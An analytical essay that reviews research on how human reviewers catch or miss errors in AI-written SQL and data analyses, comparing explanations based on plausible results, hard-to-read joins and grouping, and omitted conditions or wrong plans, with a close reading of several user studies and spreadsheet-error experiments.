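Physicists had recognized the problem by 1932. UBC's *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides, quotes a *Physical Review* passage from that year on how easy it is to "unconsciously work toward a certain value", for instance by looking for corrections that move a result in the desired direction. The slides describe how Dunnington guarded against this when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The formula needed an angle in his apparatus, and he used a nominal value of 340 degrees until he had finished the analysis. He then measured the true angle, put it into the formula and published the result. Until he measured the angle, he could not know whether his answer matched anyone's expectations.

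This method is called blind analysis. Stanford News (2015) describes it as changing the data so that scientists do not know their results until they have mostly completed the analysis. In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for its wider use in biology, psychology and the social sciences. Such techniques were already common in some fields of physics, according to PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science, biology research*. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* describes a version for psychology in which a data manager hides the outcome from the analyst until the analyst has settled on a plan.

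A reviewer of an AI-written analysis could do something similar. Software could multiply every amount by a secret factor, say 7, and call the regions A and B. The fan-out would then give averages of 728 and 630, which look neither right nor wrong. The reviewer would have to check that the query matches the question before approving it, and might notice that the joined table has 11 parcel rows for 9 orders. However, the same factor would disguise the cents error, which anyone can see in the real figures, so the reviewer would need to look at those after settling their opinion of the query.

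Dutta and Moharir propose a related rule, which is that the agent should by default specify its calculation before it sees any values in the data. Otherwise, it may fill in a vague plan afterwards and give a plausible account of a calculation it never committed to. They allow exceptions for tasks such as finding outliers, provided the agent records why it needed the values. Their experiment did not test the rule, and it is also unknown whether hiding the figures would help human reviewers of AI-written analyses.

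### Where expectations come from

The main objection to this view is that a reviewer who doesn't know what result to expect finds almost any number plausible. Dong and colleagues report a case of this kind from the round in which the experts worked alone. A biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

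To predict which errors people will miss, the view therefore needs an account of how people come to expect one number and not another. One obvious source is familiarity with earlier figures, which people can lose when they get their numbers from data agents. Peng and Zhao (2026), who work on Anthropic's data team, point out in *Self-service data analytics in Slack* that a dashboard surrounds a figure with trend lines and related measures, which support what they call a "sniff test". Someone who asks an agent in a chat channel may get only one or two numbers. Peng and Zhao expect people who rarely look at that kind of data to accept a wrong answer when it is stated confidently.

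Missing plausible-looking errors also affects how companies measure accuracy. Between formal tests, Peng and Zhao use the rate of thumbs-down reactions and corrections in each business area as a stand-in for correctness. That rate includes only errors that someone notices. An area where nobody knows roughly what the figures should be could have many wrong answers but few complaints.

People also form expectations by doing the analysis themselves. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, an OpenAI finance analyst who wanted to compare revenue across regions and customer groups used to spend hours searching for datasets, checking their structure and writing queries. Now the analyst types a question and gets a chart in minutes. During those hours, the analyst would also have learned roughly how many customers there were and which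 months looked odd.

Finally, the reviewer's expectation can come from the AI. Gu and colleagues observed one analyst check the count of returned items by working out the answer from the original data, following the AI's explanation and code. The result matched, and the analyst accepted it. But the match could only confirm that the AI had carried out its own plan, and the plan was wrong because it counted units instead of products. Another analyst at first doubted the flight figures, which were in fact wrong, but decided that they "looked more or less correct" after comparing them with the AI's explanation and code.

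The view that reviewers miss errors whose results look plausible is hard to refute unless researchers measure reviewers' expectations separately, since anyone can call an error plausible after reviewers have missed it. An experiment could ask each reviewer to write down the lowest and highest figures they would believe before seeing the result. It could then plant fan-outs (joins that duplicate rows), wrong filters and wrong keys that change the result by the same amount. If reviewers missed the fan-outs more often than the filters even when both results fell outside their ranges, the size of the change could not be the whole explanation.

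## The view that errors in joins and grouping are the hardest to catch

According to this view, some operations are harder to check than others, even for a reviewer who opens the code. A reviewer can check a filter by comparing its value with the question. To check a join or a grouping, the reviewer has to know how the tables relate and what each row stands for. The view therefore predicts that reviewers miss more errors in joins and grouping than in filters, even when the results look equally believable. If reviewers instead judged only the size of a number, they would miss a fan-out and a wrong filter equally often when both shifted a total by the same amount.

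### Local and non-local errors

Suppose the model in the worked example had written `'2026-02'` instead of `'2026-03'`. The manager asked about March, so anyone who reads that line can see the mistake. An error is local if a reviewer can spot it from the question and one line of the query alone.

The fan-out comes from combining two lines that are each correct on their own. One adds the parcels table, matching parcels to orders by order number, which is the right key. The other sums the amounts just as the correct query does. Together they count money twice, but only because the company sent some orders in two parcels. Neither the question nor the code mentions split deliveries, so the reviewer has to know about them already or look at the data.

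With a non-local error, it can even be unclear which line is wrong. *Qr-Hint* (Hu, Gilad and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that helps teachers correct students' SQL. In one example, the task is to rank the bars a customer visits by price, for each beer she likes. The student's query pairs each bar with the bars that charge more for the same beer, then counts the pairs. The most expensive bar has no pair, so it drops out of the result and the second most expensive takes first place. The fix is to change "more than" to "at least", so that each bar also counts itself. But the teacher's reference answer uses the two copies of the price table in swapped roles, so its comparison is "at most". Copying that sign into the student's query would create a new error. *Qr-Hint* concludes that it is often impossible to declare one part of a query wrong, because someone could change the rest to make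 up for it.

A query can have the wrong grain even when each of its parts looks right. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave participants a query that was meant to find customers who had only ever visited gas stations that sell their preferred product. The query checks each visit separately and returns the customer if that station sells the product, so it includes a customer who visited ten stations, only one of which sells it. Each row represents one visit, but the question is about a customer's whole history. A reviewer who only checks that the code includes visits, stations and the preferred product can miss the error, because all three are there.

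These distinctions do not correspond exactly to the clauses of SQL. The faulty comparison in the bar query is in the WHERE clause, where filters go, but a reviewer can't judge it without understanding how the query pairs the bars. In the worked example, moving two correct conditions from ON to WHERE produced the wrong population. But if a manager asks about regions and the query groups by product, anyone can see the grouping error. A study that sorts errors by clause will mix local and non-local errors in most of its categories.

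The view is also about reading SQL, and the parts that are hard to read may differ from the parts that are hard to write. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), the model that wrote the queries was right on 48 percent of questions that needed no join and 45 percent of those that needed three or more.

### How 26 people repaired wrong queries

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, measured how often people repaired each type of error. The wrong queries came from four text-to-SQL systems run on Spider, a benchmark of questions about many databases. Four researchers compared samples of these queries with the correct ones until their error categories were stable, and two researchers then labeled the rest, with substantial agreement.

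Each label records the clause that contains the error, such as WHERE, JOIN or GROUP BY, and what the system got wrong: a table, a column, a value, a condition, an aggregation function (for example, counting instead of summing), or a missing or unnecessary clause. A query can have several labels. For a Spider question about how many games all the students had played, all four systems counted the rows of one table instead of adding up a column in another. The researchers marked the table, the column and the function as wrong.

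The user study had already appeared in a conference paper by Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023). It involved 26 people aged 20 to 30 from a private university in the American Midwest. Nine were novices who barely knew SQL, ten had taken an introductory course or understood the syntax, and seven were experienced. Each had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible and finished 22 on average, which is about two minutes per query. A program picked the wrong queries at random from the output of three systems and assigned one of four kinds of support to each:

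- direct editing of the query, with no extra help
- a plain-language explanation that breaks the query into steps and displays the result of each
- a diagram of the tables and columns in the query
- a chatbot that asks about the query and revises it

The kind of support made little difference to how many queries participants repaired. They repaired 55 percent by direct editing, 56 percent with the explanations, 60 percent with the diagrams and 53 percent with the chatbot. If the four were equally effective, chance would produce differences at least this large about 82 percent of the time. Half of the participants ranked the explanations as the most useful support, and 16 of the 26 ranked the chatbot last.

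The comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one because the researchers counted a task as direct editing whenever a participant ignored the tool and edited the query. Experienced participants ignored the tools about half the time or more, so the direct-editing group gained many tasks from people who knew SQL well. This could have hidden a modest benefit from the tools.

### Two sets of results for the same errors

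Ning and colleagues compared how often people repaired different types of query error. Participants repaired 48 percent of queries with a join error, 55 percent of those with a GROUP BY error and 56 percent of those with a WHERE error. They did best with wrong values (61 percent) and worst with wrong tables (47 percent). The researchers attribute this to locality. Value errors occur only in WHERE clauses, take few steps to fix and have little connection with the rest of the query, whereas joining tables requires understanding the whole query.

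However, another table in the same paper gives very different averages for the same error types. It compares the four kinds of support within each type, and its final averages should be close to those above:

| Error | Comparison of error types | Comparison of kinds of support |
|---|---|---|
| JOIN clause | 48% | 40% |
| WHERE clause | 56% | 46% |
| GROUP BY clause | 55% | 30% |
| ORDER BY clause (sorting) | 53% | 32% |
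| SELECT clause (what to return) | 53% | 61% |
| Wrong table | 47% | 36% |
| Wrong column | 54% | 57% |
| Missing or unnecessary clause | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong value | 61% | 33% |
| Wrong condition | 60% | 33% |
| Wrong aggregation function | 51% | 27% |

The two columns rank the error types differently. Among the five clauses, GROUP BY errors are nearly the easiest in the comparison of error types but the hardest in the comparison of kinds of support. Wrong values are the easiest mistake in the first comparison and one of the hardest in the second. Average repair times also conflict. Join errors took longer to repair than WHERE errors in one set of results (147 seconds versus 132) but less time in the other (105 versus 116).

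The paper does not explain why the two sets of figures differ. Both appear in the 2023 conference paper and again in the journal version, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024). The only clue is a remark that, for each condition in a statistical test, the researchers sampled the data "evenly and randomly". They may have drawn equal numbers of tasks for each kind of support and calculated the averages from those samples.

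The printed percentages fit this explanation. In the comparison of kinds of support, every rate matches a whole number of tasks, out of 45 for each clause and out of 60 for each kind of mistake. But four groups of 60 would require 240 tasks with a wrong aggregation function. Only about 4 percent of the three systems' faulty queries had that error, so the 572 or so tasks in the study would have included roughly 24. Unless the program favored rare errors when it picked queries, the samples must have repeated some tasks many times, which would make the rates for rare errors very unstable.

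Sampling is unlikely to explain the difference in rates for wrong values, though. About 23 percent of the faulty queries had a wrong value, which would be roughly 130 tasks, and a random sample of those would almost never lower the rate from 61 percent to 33 percent. The two analyses may have used different tasks or scored them differently.

The comparison of error types fits the overall success rate of 56 percent better than the comparison of kinds of support does. The rates for error types average 53 percent across the clauses and 54 percent across the kinds of mistake, while those in the comparison of kinds of support average 42 and 39 percent. This is a reason to give the first comparison more weight, but not a conclusive one, because a query with several errors lowers the rates of several types at once.

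Participants did worse on join errors than on WHERE errors in both analyses, by 8 points in one and 6 in the other. This is the study's strongest support for the view, but the gap is small. If the mix of errors in the study matched the mix in the systems' output, participants saw about 200 queries with WHERE errors and 160 with join errors. The margin of error on the difference would then be about 10 points either way, so the true gap could be zero. Ning and colleagues tested for differences between kinds of support but report no test for differences between error types. The study's results for grouping are inconsistent.

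The difficulty of the whole query mattered much more than the type of error. Participants repaired 73 percent of the queries that Spider rates as easy, 63 percent of the medium ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Spider's ratings depend on the complexity of a query's structure and the SQL keywords it uses. The result therefore fits the idea that people struggle with code that is hard to follow, whether or not the mistake is in a join. The hard queries may also have been repaired less often simply because long queries take more work to rewrite in two minutes.

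### Repairing an error and noticing one

The study's success rates don't show how often reviewers would catch errors at work. Every query in the study was wrong, and participants had watched a tutorial on fixing errors, whereas a reviewer at work doesn't know whether an analysis contains a mistake. Participants could also fail for different reasons. They could overlook the error, blame the wrong line, or find the error but not know enough SQL to fix it. Lack of SQL knowledge was probably a common reason, since nine of the 26 participants were novices. Because no queries were correct, the study also couldn't measure false alarms.

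The researchers also dropped the tasks that participants skipped without changing the query, which were less than 10 percent of the total. Participants may have seen nothing wrong in some of these. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of repair, but they were the closest thing in the data to errors that got past a reviewer.

Some of the errors had visible symptoms. One participant using the step-by-step explanations realized there was a problem on seeing that "the retrieved result was empty". Mistakes such as a join on the wrong key can produce an empty result, but they often have no visible symptoms.

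Wrong values may also have seemed easier to catch in the user study than they usually are, because some produced obviously wrong results. Among faulty queries with a wrong value from two of the three systems, nearly 40 percent had the wrong capitalization. In a database that distinguishes capitals, a filter for "Yes" matches nothing in a column that contains "yes", so the participant sees an empty table or a count of zero. Participants may have done well on these errors because the result was absurd, rather than because the mistake was in one place. The filter errors that worry companies, such as failing to exclude refunds, don't produce such obvious signs.

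The queries are also old and fairly simple. The three systems that wrote them predate GPT-4, and Ning and colleagues added a GPT-4 system only to their later analysis of error types. They also left out Spider's most difficult questions. Current models rarely make mistakes with capital letters and write much longer queries, so a modern analysis would have a very different mix of errors.

In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, analysts had to notice the errors themselves. The three errors they missed most often all concerned what the AI counted or averaged, which gives some support to the claim about grouping errors. But the study had only eight flawed analyses, and they differed in many other ways.

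### Newer experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often people catch each type of error in AI-written SQL. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) and *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) break down their results by error type, but they tested automated checkers. A few recent studies with people give indirect evidence.

The results in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) go against this view. Twenty people who knew SQL answered 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Half used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could read and edit, and the other half wrote their own. Those with the tool correctly answered 42.5 percent of the questions that needed one table and simple filters, 55 percent of those that needed joins with aggregation or grouping, and 40 percent of those that needed nested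 queries, several joins and more complicated conditions. The people who wrote their own SQL also did better on the joins and grouping (77.5 percent) than on the single-table questions (65 percent).

One of the single-table questions was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the AI tool submitted a filter that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted people called Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. They missed the mistake even though it was in one line, next to a hint that gave the name without the wildcard symbols. This counts against the claim that people catch local errors easily, and it fits the view that they accept believable numbers.

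The percentages are weak evidence, however. Each is based on only 40 answers, four from each of ten people, so a gap of 12.5 points could easily be due to chance. The hints named the columns and operators to use, which must have made joins easier. The final answers also depend on the model's mistakes as well as the users' ability to spot them. Because the tool did not record the model's first query, it is unclear whether users missed more errors on the single-table questions or started with more. Ipeirotis and Zheng acknowledge that their data can't show whether people catch queries that run without an error message but give wrong results, and they propose testing this by planting errors.

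Sullivan and colleagues studied errors that are about as non-local as SQL allows. Their 16 participants had up to 20 minutes to repair each query and could use ChatGPT on most tasks. Two of the four queries confused "every" with "at least one", like the gas station query, or made a similar mistake. The other two used recursion, in which a query repeatedly builds on its own earlier results. One was meant to find customers whose consumption grew for three months in a row, but it compared each month with the starting month instead of the month before. It would therefore count a customer whose consumption went from 100 to 150 and then to 120 as growing continuously.

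Participants finished 37 of 59 attempts, and 24 of those 37 repairs were correct. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding the question and the query, and 1.3 minutes fixing the query. On five attempts they never started a repair, and four of those involved recursion. So when an error depends on how the parts of a query work together, most of the effort seems to go into understanding the query. But the participants knew that the queries were wrong, and the study included no simple filter errors for comparison.

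*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) tested whether people judge a query better when they see it in smaller blocks. Participants proficient in SQL checked one candidate query for each of two tasks. They saw one query whole and the other in blocks, and half of them had the formats swapped. With the blocks, participants caught errors that they missed in whole queries, and they did not reject correct queries. This supports the idea that reviewers miss errors because the code is hard to follow.

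The mistakes participants found were not what this view would lead one to expect, though. Participants named the defect in 12 of their 14 rejections of wrong queries. The examples given are a query that kept only one of several tied rows, a condition that could never apply because an earlier one already covered it, and a division that cut off the decimals of an average. Each is in a line or two, and none is a wrong join or grouping. A local error can still be hard to spot if there is enough code around it. Finding the right line is not always enough either, because keeping one row is a mistake only if there is a tie, and a reviewer may have to look at the data to know that.

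## The view that reviewers miss what was left out or wrongly planned

A reviewer who understands every line of a query can still approve a wrong answer if the mistake is a missing line. In the worked example, the model left out the condition on order status, so a refunded $100 was counted in the South's total. The remaining lines select March, match orders to customers by the right key and divide by the right number of people. They all fit the manager's question, and none of them involves refunds.

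A third explanation of missed errors is that people review by reacting to what is in front of them, so they question a wrong month or an odd column name but overlook a missing group, variable or condition. A wrong plan is also hard to notice when everything they see is consistent with it. If the model wrongly takes "average spend" to mean the average order and writes a correct query for that, the explanation, code and result will all agree. A reviewer who checks the analysis against its plan will then find no error.

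Unlike the other two views, this one predicts that a filter left out of the code is harder to catch than a faulty join, because the join is there to read. If reviewers missed errors because some operations are hard to follow, they would seldom miss a filter, which is easy to read. Even a surprising result might not help much, because a reviewer who looks in the code for the cause will see only correct lines.

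To find an omission, a reviewer has to know what should be there. Some of this is clear from the question. The manager asked about March, so a query with no month in it is visibly incomplete. The data may also help, since a careful reader who sees "refunded" in a status column could wonder about refunds. But neither the question nor the data shows that the company leaves refunds out of its reports, so only a reviewer who already knows this can notice that the query should have excluded them. According to this view, reviewers are most likely to miss omissions like this one.

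### Planning errors, execution errors and omissions

Much of the evidence comes from research on spreadsheets, particularly by Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, uses psychologists' distinction between planning and execution errors. In a planning error, a person sets out to do the wrong thing, so doing it well does not help. In an execution error, the plan is right but the person makes a slip, such as clicking on the wrong cell, or a lapse, which is usually a failure of memory.

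An omission can come from either a lapse or a planning error, because the word describes the finished work, not its cause. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, describes an experiment in which people built a spreadsheet about two walls. Crews of two would work three eight-hour days on a wall, which makes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labor. Many participants left out one of the three numbers. Leaving out the crew size, for example, gives 24 hours, and the formula still looks normal. Panko classes these omissions as lapses, because the participants had too many numbers to remember. A model that includes refunds because it was not given the company's rule has made a planning error, although its query also leaves something out.

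In that experiment, omissions made up 53 percent of all errors, which Panko attributes to the wording of the task. In another, they made up 31 percent. Both figures cover omissions people made while building spreadsheets, not how often reviewers noticed them.

### What ten business professionals noticed

The most direct evidence on AI-written analyses is in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, by Virk and Liu. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, did eight tasks with 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for an invented TV company. The participants saw only an explanation of the methods and results, which the researchers had corrected wherever it misdescribed the code. Because the code ran and the explanation matched it, most of the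 remaining flaws were in the planning.

The researchers warned participants about the AI's mistakes and gave them reasons to read closely. Participants restated the AI's methods in their own words and then listed any shortcomings, including steps the AI had left out. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently. Many flaws were raised by only one person, and nobody raised some of those that could have led to a bad decision. Participants pointed out explicit flaws, such as faulty logic, more often than missing elements. In one task, the AI had to create variables to help predict sales. One flaw Virk and Liu list for this task is the lack of any variable for the delayed effect of marketing, such as an advertisement that sells a television a week later. None of the ten participants named the variables the AI should have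 added. In another task, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this too, although noticing it takes knowledge of their own field and no technical knowledge.

This pattern supports the view, but it is an observation about written answers. Virk and Liu do not report separate catch rates for explicit flaws and missing elements. Omissions are also open-ended. A reader could object that the AI ignored holidays, the weather or a competitor's sale, and somebody has to decide which of these the analysis needed.

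Some of the flaws that participants missed were choices the AI had made. When asked to find the conditions that would maximize sales, the AI considered only values within the range the company had already tried, so it left out the obvious option of spending more on advertising than ever before. All ten participants overlooked this limit, which fits the claim that people accept a plan once they see it carried out.

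Participants raised 79 flaws. About 72 percent involved technical content, 33 percent involved marketing knowledge, and 41 percent required neither, with some flaws in more than one category. The exact percentages fit a total of 54 but not 79, so the 79 may count a flaw again each time another person raised it. If so, only one or two people on average raised each flaw. The percentages show that people without technical training can criticize technical work, but not what share of the technical flaws went unnoticed.

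Every analysis in the survey had at least one flaw, so the survey doesn't measure how often reviewers object to a flawless analysis. Some of their objections were wrong, though. For instance, a real estate manager wanted the AI to use more data to test its model than to train it, which reverses the usual practice.

Participants might have done better if they had seen the code, but older research gives little reason to expect much improvement from that alone. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, describe an experiment in which people looked for planted errors in a spreadsheet. Those who could see the formulas found no more errors than those who saw only the numbers, and overall people found about 50 percent of the errors.

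### Separating the steps and listing alternatives

Virk and Liu then tested whether people overlook the AI's choices because the choices are buried in paragraphs of text, or because readers don't realize that the AI could have done something else. They recruited 18 new participants under the same criteria and generated new AI responses to the eight tasks, this time separating the method into clearly marked steps. Half of the responses each person saw also listed two plausible alternatives for each step. Nine people judged each version of each task.

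Separating the steps made a substantial difference for only one flaw. The AI was asked to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000.

| Version of the response | Participants who caught the untested prices |
|---|---|
| Original paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

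The AI left out prices that the question names, so a participant could find the flaw by comparing the question with the method. The separate steps may also have made the single price easier to see. The result therefore suggests that people can catch an omission when the question lists what to check for. The question about sales peaks, by contrast, did not mention holidays.

The numbers are too small to be sure of any of this. If separate steps with and without alternatives were equally effective, a gap as large as 8 of 9 against 4 of 9 would appear by chance about 13 percent of the time. For separate steps against the original paragraphs, the figure is about 14 percent. The researchers also singled out this flaw because it showed the largest change, and the more flaws a study examines, the more likely it is that one of them will change a lot by chance. The comparison with the first survey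 is weaker still because the AI's responses were new as well as differently arranged.

Showing reviewers alternatives tests the view more directly. If people miss a choice because nothing on the page suggests another option, printing other options should help. In many cases it had little effect, even when an alternative pointed directly to the shortcoming. This counts against the strongest version of the view, but the alternatives were often technical, and two participants complained about that. A marketing associate, for example, may not benefit from reading that the AI could have used support vector regression.

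On four of the eight tasks, however, participants who saw alternatives raised by far the most flaws, though these flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that a list of options may encourage people to think harder about the whole analysis. They call this early evidence because they do not know how the effect would work and their samples are too small for definite conclusions about either format. Neither professional experience nor time spent on a task explained why some participants recognized that an alternative was better than what the AI had done and others did not.

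### Errors that students made in a spreadsheet

Older spreadsheet research allows a direct comparison of planning and execution errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, avoided seeded errors because researchers tend to plant faults that are easy to define. They used spreadsheets that business students had built for an earlier study. Each student had projected a company's income over two years from a written description. The task had one correct solution, which made errors easy to establish.

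Other students then inspected 44 of these spreadsheets, one each. The researchers told them that the spreadsheet might or might not contain errors. For each error, the inspectors had to record the cell, describe the problem and explain how they would fix it, which is a stricter standard than expressing general doubt. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56 percent, close to the 60 percent average that Panko gives for nine spreadsheet inspection experiments.

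Inspectors found planning errors less often than execution errors, but the paper's counts do not quite add up:

| Type of error | Errors | Found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 81 | 39 | 48% |
| Execution | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Sum of the two rows | 97 | 50 | 52% |
| Total in the paper | 97 | 54 | 56% |

The two types account for only 50 of the 54 errors found. According to a note under the paper's table, the researchers could not reliably classify four errors, which may be the missing ones. But the two types already add up to all 97 errors, so either there were 101 errors or four of the 97 should not have been assigned a type. The discrepancy doesn't reverse the result, because even if all four were planning errors that inspectors found, the rate would be 43 of 81, or 53 percent, still below the 69 percent for the other type. The paper also gives the number of inspectors as 44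 in one place and 33 in another. Only 44 fits a design with 44 spreadsheets and one inspector for each.

Only one person inspected each spreadsheet, so the 48 percent detection rate for planning errors does not show whether other inspectors would have missed the same ones. The rate for execution errors is based on only 16 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 86 percent, so the gap between the two types could be due to chance.

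The number of planning errors matters at least as much as the difference in catch rates. Going by the rows for the two types, inspectors missed 42 planning errors and 5 execution errors. If they had caught both types at the same rate, most of the errors they missed would still have been planning errors. The same may be true of current AI models, since Li and colleagues' audit of Grok 4.5 found far more misread tasks than errors in carrying out the analysis.

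### Why two checking programs flagged almost nothing

Aurigemma and Panko also used the same 97 errors to test two programs that flag suspicious cells for a person to examine: Excel's error checker and the student version of Spreadsheet Professional, a commercial product. Five students who already knew where the errors were ran both programs and recorded every flag that might have helped an inspector. The researchers told them to give the programs the benefit of the doubt.

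With 97 errors, five students and two programs, there were 970 opportunities for a useful flag. Only five were recorded (about 0.5 percent), all by the same student, two for planning errors and three for execution errors. The percentage makes the programs look slightly worse than they were, because it counts every error ten times. Still, the programs found at most 5 of the 97 errors, while the human inspectors found 54. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014), a later journal article, also reports very poor results from two such programs for every category of error.

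Programs had done much better in earlier tests with planted errors. In one, four programs caught between 27 and 84 percent of 17 errors. Aurigemma and Panko suggest that researchers had mostly planted the kinds of error the programs were designed to find. Their own study tested only the flags, not other features such as maps of a spreadsheet's structure, so its results may understate what a skilled user could do with the programs.

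*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) explains why this kind of software would miss an omission. Suppose a company has ten important costs and the person who builds the spreadsheet forgets one. The other nine rows are correct, and the total adds them up correctly. People who forget a cost are unlikely to leave a blank row for it, though supporters of the programs had argued that such a row would reveal the omission. A formula that uses the wrong method may also contain no sign of the error.

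Similarly, a program with fixed rules could report a misspelled column in the query that keeps refunds, but it could not flag the missing condition on refunds unless someone had given it the company's rule. The AI models that now review analyses can also read the question and the table descriptions, but they can miss omissions too.

### Omissions in other experiments

Few experiments report a separate catch rate for omissions, and those that do disagree. In the best-known inspection study, Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), sixty students looked for eight seeded errors in a spreadsheet. They had to work for the full 45 minutes, according to Panko's *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (2006). Working alone, they caught 63 percent of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and the groups reported 83 percent. The groups found no new errors when they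 met. They only combined what their members had already found, which helped most with the errors that were hardest to detect.

Panko states that the students in the 1999 experiment detected omissions much less often than other errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that detection rates approached 90 percent only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas, and were far lower for errors of logic, long formulas and omissions. Neither account gives a percentage for omissions.

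Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001), in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection*, found that detection depended on the type of error, its prominence and practice. Their summary gives no rates either. According to Powell and colleagues, practice improved the detection of logic errors and omissions more than that of mechanical errors. This suggests that people can learn to look for what is missing, and that they find it difficult partly because they are not used to it.

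Three other sources do give figures. Panko summarizes an experiment that the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood published in 1984, in which students solved mathematical problems and Allwood recorded which of their own errors they noticed as they worked. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2004 master's thesis by Warren Anderson, who asked 65 people with an average of nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience to find 15 planted errors. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives rough estimates that combine the results of various studies.

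| Source | Errors that leave something out | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Allwood (own work) | skipped steps: 0% | execution 83%, method 48%, higher-level mathematics 25% |
| Anderson (planted errors) | omitted variable: 58% | average of all 15 errors: 37% |
| Panko (rough estimates) | modeling errors, including omissions: about 0% | slips and lapses 85–99%, formula errors 40–60% |

Allwood's result is the strongest evidence for this view. Skipped steps made up only 9 percent of students' errors but 29 percent of the errors left at the end, because students never noticed one spontaneously. However, these students were checking their own work as they did it. Someone who skips a step probably believes it is done or unnecessary, while a reviewer starts without that belief.

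Anderson's result points the other way. Of his 15 errors, people were most likely to find the omitted variable. They found some errors visible in the cells much less often, including a faulty lookup formula (6 percent) and a number stored as text (15 percent). Perhaps the missing variable appeared elsewhere in the spreadsheet, so readers could see that a formula should have used it. If so, the omission was more like the untested prices than the forgotten holidays. This is a guess, because Aurigemma and Panko give only a short label for each error.

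An error's label can also be a poor guide to how often people find it. Two of Anderson's errors involved COUNTIF, the spreadsheet function that counts cells meeting a condition. People found one 51 percent of the time and the other 8 percent of the time, a larger gap than between some errors with different labels.

The estimate of about 0 percent is the weakest of the three. Panko calls the numbers rough, and the category includes misunderstood requirements as well as omissions. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the finding that inspectors caught 48 percent of planning errors in 2010, although planning errors are a broader category that includes formulas based on the wrong method. Reviewers probably find omissions less often than simple slips, but the evidence does not show that they never find them.

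In Gu and colleagues' experiment on AI-written analyses, every analyst who checked the Nivea list, which was missing a brand, noticed an issue. The three errors that analysts missed most often were all wrong plans that the AI had carried out faithfully. Each task had few analysts, so this is only weak evidence that a wrong plan can be harder to notice than an omission when the data show what is missing.

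### Sorting the errors in the worked example

Any of the errors in the worked example could have come from a wrong plan or from a failure to carry out the right one:

| Error | As a planning error | As an execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Refund kept | The model does not know that reports leave out refunds | It knows but forgets the condition |
| Only buyers counted | It takes "customers" to mean people who bought something | It wants all registered customers but puts two conditions after WHERE |
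| Average per order | It takes "average spend" to mean the average order | It wants spend per customer but averages the rows |
| Orders joined to parcels | It assumes that every order has one parcel | It forgets to remove a table it no longer needs |
| Orders matched on account number | It believes that this number identifies the customer | It picks the wrong column by accident |
| Amounts read in cents | It believes that the table is in dollars | It forgets to convert the amounts |

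Only the misspelled column clearly belongs to one group, slips. In every other row, the query and the result would be the same whichever explanation is true. Similarly, Powell and colleagues write that when a complicated spreadsheet formula gives the wrong result, an auditor cannot tell from the formula whether its author misunderstood the problem, lacked knowledge or mistyped something.

Researchers can disagree about how to classify an error even when they know what the task was. Panko recalls an experiment in which three participants added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher called this a logic error and the other a mechanical error, and they settled on "mechanical" after discussing it. This was their only disagreement among 209 errors, so the categories can work well when the task is simple. The meaning of "omission" also varies. Panko uses it for something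 missing from the whole model, while another classification of spreadsheet errors uses it for a formula that refers to a blank cell.

A loose definition of omission would also make the view impossible to refute, because almost any error can be described as an omission. The fan-out can be described as a missing step that reduces parcels to one row per order, and the wrong key as a missing check that account numbers match customers. A stricter rule would count an error as an omission only if a reviewer could correct the query by adding to it, without changing or deleting anything. The missing condition on refunds and the missing conversion from cents qualify. Counting only buyers, averaging per order and using the wrong key do not, because the reviewer has to move or replace part of the query. The fan-out remains ambiguous because a reviewer could correct it either by deleting the parcels table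 or by adding a step that removes the repeated rows.

Planning errors are also harder to tell from execution errors when an AI does the analysis, because the distinction depends on what the author intended. Researchers can watch people work or ask them what they meant, but for a model the nearest substitute is the written account that comes with the result. If the account describes an average over all registered customers and the code divides by buyers, a reviewer can find the conflict by comparing the two. If the account describes an average over buyers, the code matches it, but the manager can see from the account alone that this is the wrong group.

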